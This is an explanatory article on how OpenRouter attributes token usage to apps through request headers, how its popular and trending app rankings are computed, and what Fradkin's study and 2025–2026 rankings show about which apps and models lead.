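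OpenRouter also merges related addresses. Pages on the same website normally count as one app, and OpenRouter adds the traffic of known aliases to a single "canonical visible app". It doesn't publish a list of the addresses it merges. It advises developers to send their main domain and to use subdomains only for separate apps.

A developer who wants to track an app's use privately can send a fourth header, X-OpenRouter-App-Visibility, with the value "hidden". The header works only on the request that creates the app. If the app already exists, perhaps because someone once used it to sign in to OpenRouter, the developer has to contact support to hide it.

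The header for hiding an app is fairly new, as OpenRouter did not yet offer it in June 2026. In March, OpenRouter's *App Attribution* described the address, title and category headers as optional, but by June OpenRouter called the address "required". This change may only have clarified the rule, since the March version already described the address as the primary identifier.

### Four requests

Suppose a note-taking app sends the same 21,000-token request in four different ways.

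| What the app sends | Added to the model's total | Added to a public app total |
|---|---|---|
| Address and title | Yes | Yes, under that title |
| Title only | Yes | No |
| Neither | Yes | No |
| Address of a hidden app | Probably | No, but the developer can see it in private analytics |

The last row includes "probably" because OpenRouter doesn't state whether a hidden app's tokens count towards the model rankings, but it doesn't list hidden apps among the traffic it excludes from the model data.

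The third row may have exceptions. In May 2026, OpenRouter announced that it now correctly labelled requests from seven coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in customers' activity logs. It didn't explain how it recognises them or whether the labels affect the public rankings.

### Who opts in

OpenRouter describes the entries on its apps page as the largest public apps and agents "opting into usage tracking". An app opts in by sending its address, and it is then public unless its developer hid it at the start. The developer makes this choice for everyone who uses the software.

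Simon Willison's llm-openrouter plugin connects his command-line tool to OpenRouter. The plugin sends the address and title headers, so its public page adds up the use of everyone who runs it. On 3 August 2025 the total was 520 million tokens, of which 480 million went to Qwen3 14B. Willison guessed that "someone" had been sending that model a lot of traffic. If that was one person, they produced over 90% of the plugin's use that day.

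Other tools send the headers in the same way. In March 2026, *feat(openrouter): send HTTP-Referer and X-Title headers to identify app* (RomneyDa, 2026) changed the coding assistant Continue to send its address and name with every OpenRouter request, though users can replace these with their own. Continue's public total may have risen as people installed the update, even if they used it no more than before.

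Software libraries can add headers too. eric-tramel (2026) proposed this for NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer library in *feat: add generic and OpenRouter attribution headers*. In the week to 1 November 2026, DoNews ranked Portkey AI tenth among apps and LangChain fifteenth. Portkey is a gateway that companies place between their own software and AI models, and LangChain is a library for building AI applications. The total for either one can combine many separate products, so a large product built on LangChain might never appear under its own name.

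### Whether OpenRouter checks the address

OpenRouter's documentation doesn't mention any check that whoever sends a request under an app's address owns that address. It does say that "a caller of somebody else's app cannot hide it", so OpenRouter expects people other than the developer to send requests under an app's address, as is normal for software that runs on users' own computers.

Anyone could therefore probably add to another app's total by sending that app's address, though OpenRouter doesn't confirm this. They would still have to pay for the tokens or use a free model.

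One entry suggests that an app's name can also be changed. An unofficial mirror of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026), dated 7 September, lists the app at Freebuff's address as "Zazen (Freebuff fork)". Most likely, the fork, a modified copy of the program, kept Freebuff's address but sent its own title, which renamed the entry for everyone. CNFOL, a Chinese finance site that also carries the weekly column published on DoNews, listed Freebuff under its usual name for the week to 11 October. The entry had 9.31 trillion tokens in September, and outsiders can't tell how many came from the fork.

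### Popular and trending

OpenRouter can sort apps in two ways. "Popular" ranks them by total tokens in the chosen period. "Trending" ranks them by how far they exceed their recent average:

trending score = tokens in this period − average tokens in the three previous periods of the same length

If an app processed 40, 50 and 60 billion tokens in three successive weeks and 100 billion in the fourth, its score is 50 billion, the difference between the fourth week's total and the average of the first three. OpenRouter leaves out apps with no growth above their average.

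This formula favours large apps, whereas the trending list for models uses percentages and can favour small ones. An app that usually processes 10 trillion tokens a week needs to grow by only 0.5% to match the score of 50 billion in the example. In the September mirror, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranked first on the trending list for apps with 4.46 trillion tokens, having grown by 22%. An app called ale-evol had grown by more than 999% but ranked sixth because its total was only 218 billion tokens.

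Readers can also filter either list by category, and OpenRouter then renumbers the ranks from one. An app can belong to several categories. In late November 2026, Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, ranked first for productivity and second for coding, with the same 1.75 trillion tokens in both lists, so adding the lists would count those tokens twice.

### Why app totals do not add up to model totals

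Requests sent without an address to identify the app count toward a model's total but can't be credited to any app. The sum of the public apps' totals therefore leaves out these requests, as well as the use of hidden apps.

The sixty apps listed on the page accounted for no more than about a third of OpenRouter's use. The twenty biggest apps in the September mirror total 3.8 trillion tokens, apparently for one day, and OpenRouter was averaging about 16 trillion a day at the time. The twentieth app had 29.4 billion tokens, so the forty below it could add at most 1.2 trillion.

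The rest came from smaller apps, hidden apps and requests that OpenRouter couldn't credit to any app. Those uncredited requests would include the ones from the large unidentified customer suspected of driving use of Tencent's Hy3 preview.

App totals are only roughly comparable because apps use different models, which count tokens differently. For a few apps, OpenRouter also publishes the median cost of a session with each model, so readers can compare session costs between apps that use the same model.

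### Fradkin's study of apps and models

OpenRouter's app data can also show which models an app uses. In early 2025, before the data were available to download, the economist Andrey Fradkin collected them by copying OpenRouter's pages for 296 models every day. Each page listed the top 20 public apps using that model during the week, with their token counts. Fradkin combined these lists to work out how each app divided its use among models.

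The main finding about apps was that they each use several models. In the coding agents Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Among chat apps, SillyTavern relied most on DeepSeek and Claude models, while Shapes Inc mainly used cheaper models from Google and Meta.

Fradkin concludes that users don't see any single model as the best for coding. The data fit that conclusion, but because an app's total combines all its users, they would look the same if each user were loyal to one model and different users had different favourites.

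Fradkin also looked at what happened when new models came out. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as customers took up Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but use of competing companies' models didn't visibly change. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious fall in use of any model Fradkin compared it with, which suggests it brought in new use. These comparisons assume that nothing else important happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

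The method counts an app's use of a model only if the app was among that model's top twenty. Fradkin considers this a small problem for the largest apps, because a few apps and models dominated the platform. The method also misses apps that kept their use private. Cursor, a popular code editor, either didn't use OpenRouter or didn't disclose its use at the time, but it had a public entry by September 2026. Fradkin also warns that programming and character chat are overrepresented on OpenRouter, so the results may not apply to other uses of AI.

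More recent figures also show that an app's name doesn't reliably indicate which models it uses. CNFOL reported that Claude Code used 9.49 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, the most used Claude model that week, received only 5.02 trillion tokens from all customers. At least 4.47 trillion of Claude Code's tokens, nearly half, must therefore have gone to other models from Anthropic or its competitors.

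### The leading apps in 2025 and 2026

The leading apps changed almost completely between Fradkin's study and late 2026. The August 2026 figures below come from DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌*, and the November figures come from OpenRouter's apps page. The page doesn't state what period the November totals cover, but they are consistent with a thirty-day period.

| Period | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
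|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week before 11 April 2025 | Cline, 315 billion | Roo Code, 232 billion | Shapes Inc, 38 billion | SillyTavern, 37 billion |
| Week to 9 August 2026 | Hermes Agent, 9.97 trillion | Claude Code, 2.16 trillion | Kilo Code, 1.75 trillion | Cline, 1.43 trillion |
| About 30 days to late November 2026 | Hermes Agent, 52.9 trillion | Claude Code, 46.6 trillion | Kilo Code, 22.9 trillion | pi, 18.3 trillion |

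Cline lost its lead even though its use grew. Its weekly tokens rose about 4.5-fold between April 2025 and August 2026, but the platform's total rose roughly 40-fold, to 69 trillion, so Cline's share fell from about 18% to 2%. Roo Code fell much further, to fiftieth place on 24 August, according to Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026).

Hermes Agent led for most of the autumn, but Claude Code briefly took first place in the week to 25 October. Its weekly use had more than quadrupled between early August and early October, which CNFOL links to growing use of Anthropic's new Claude 5.5 models.

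Lower in the rankings, an app's position can change quickly. OpenClaw, which led the app rankings in February 2026, lost 46% of its tokens in the week to 15 November and dropped from third to sixth. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* attributes such swings to how easily developers can switch between similar tools. The same drop could also occur if a single heavy user stopped using OpenClaw, or if OpenClaw changed the headers it sends.
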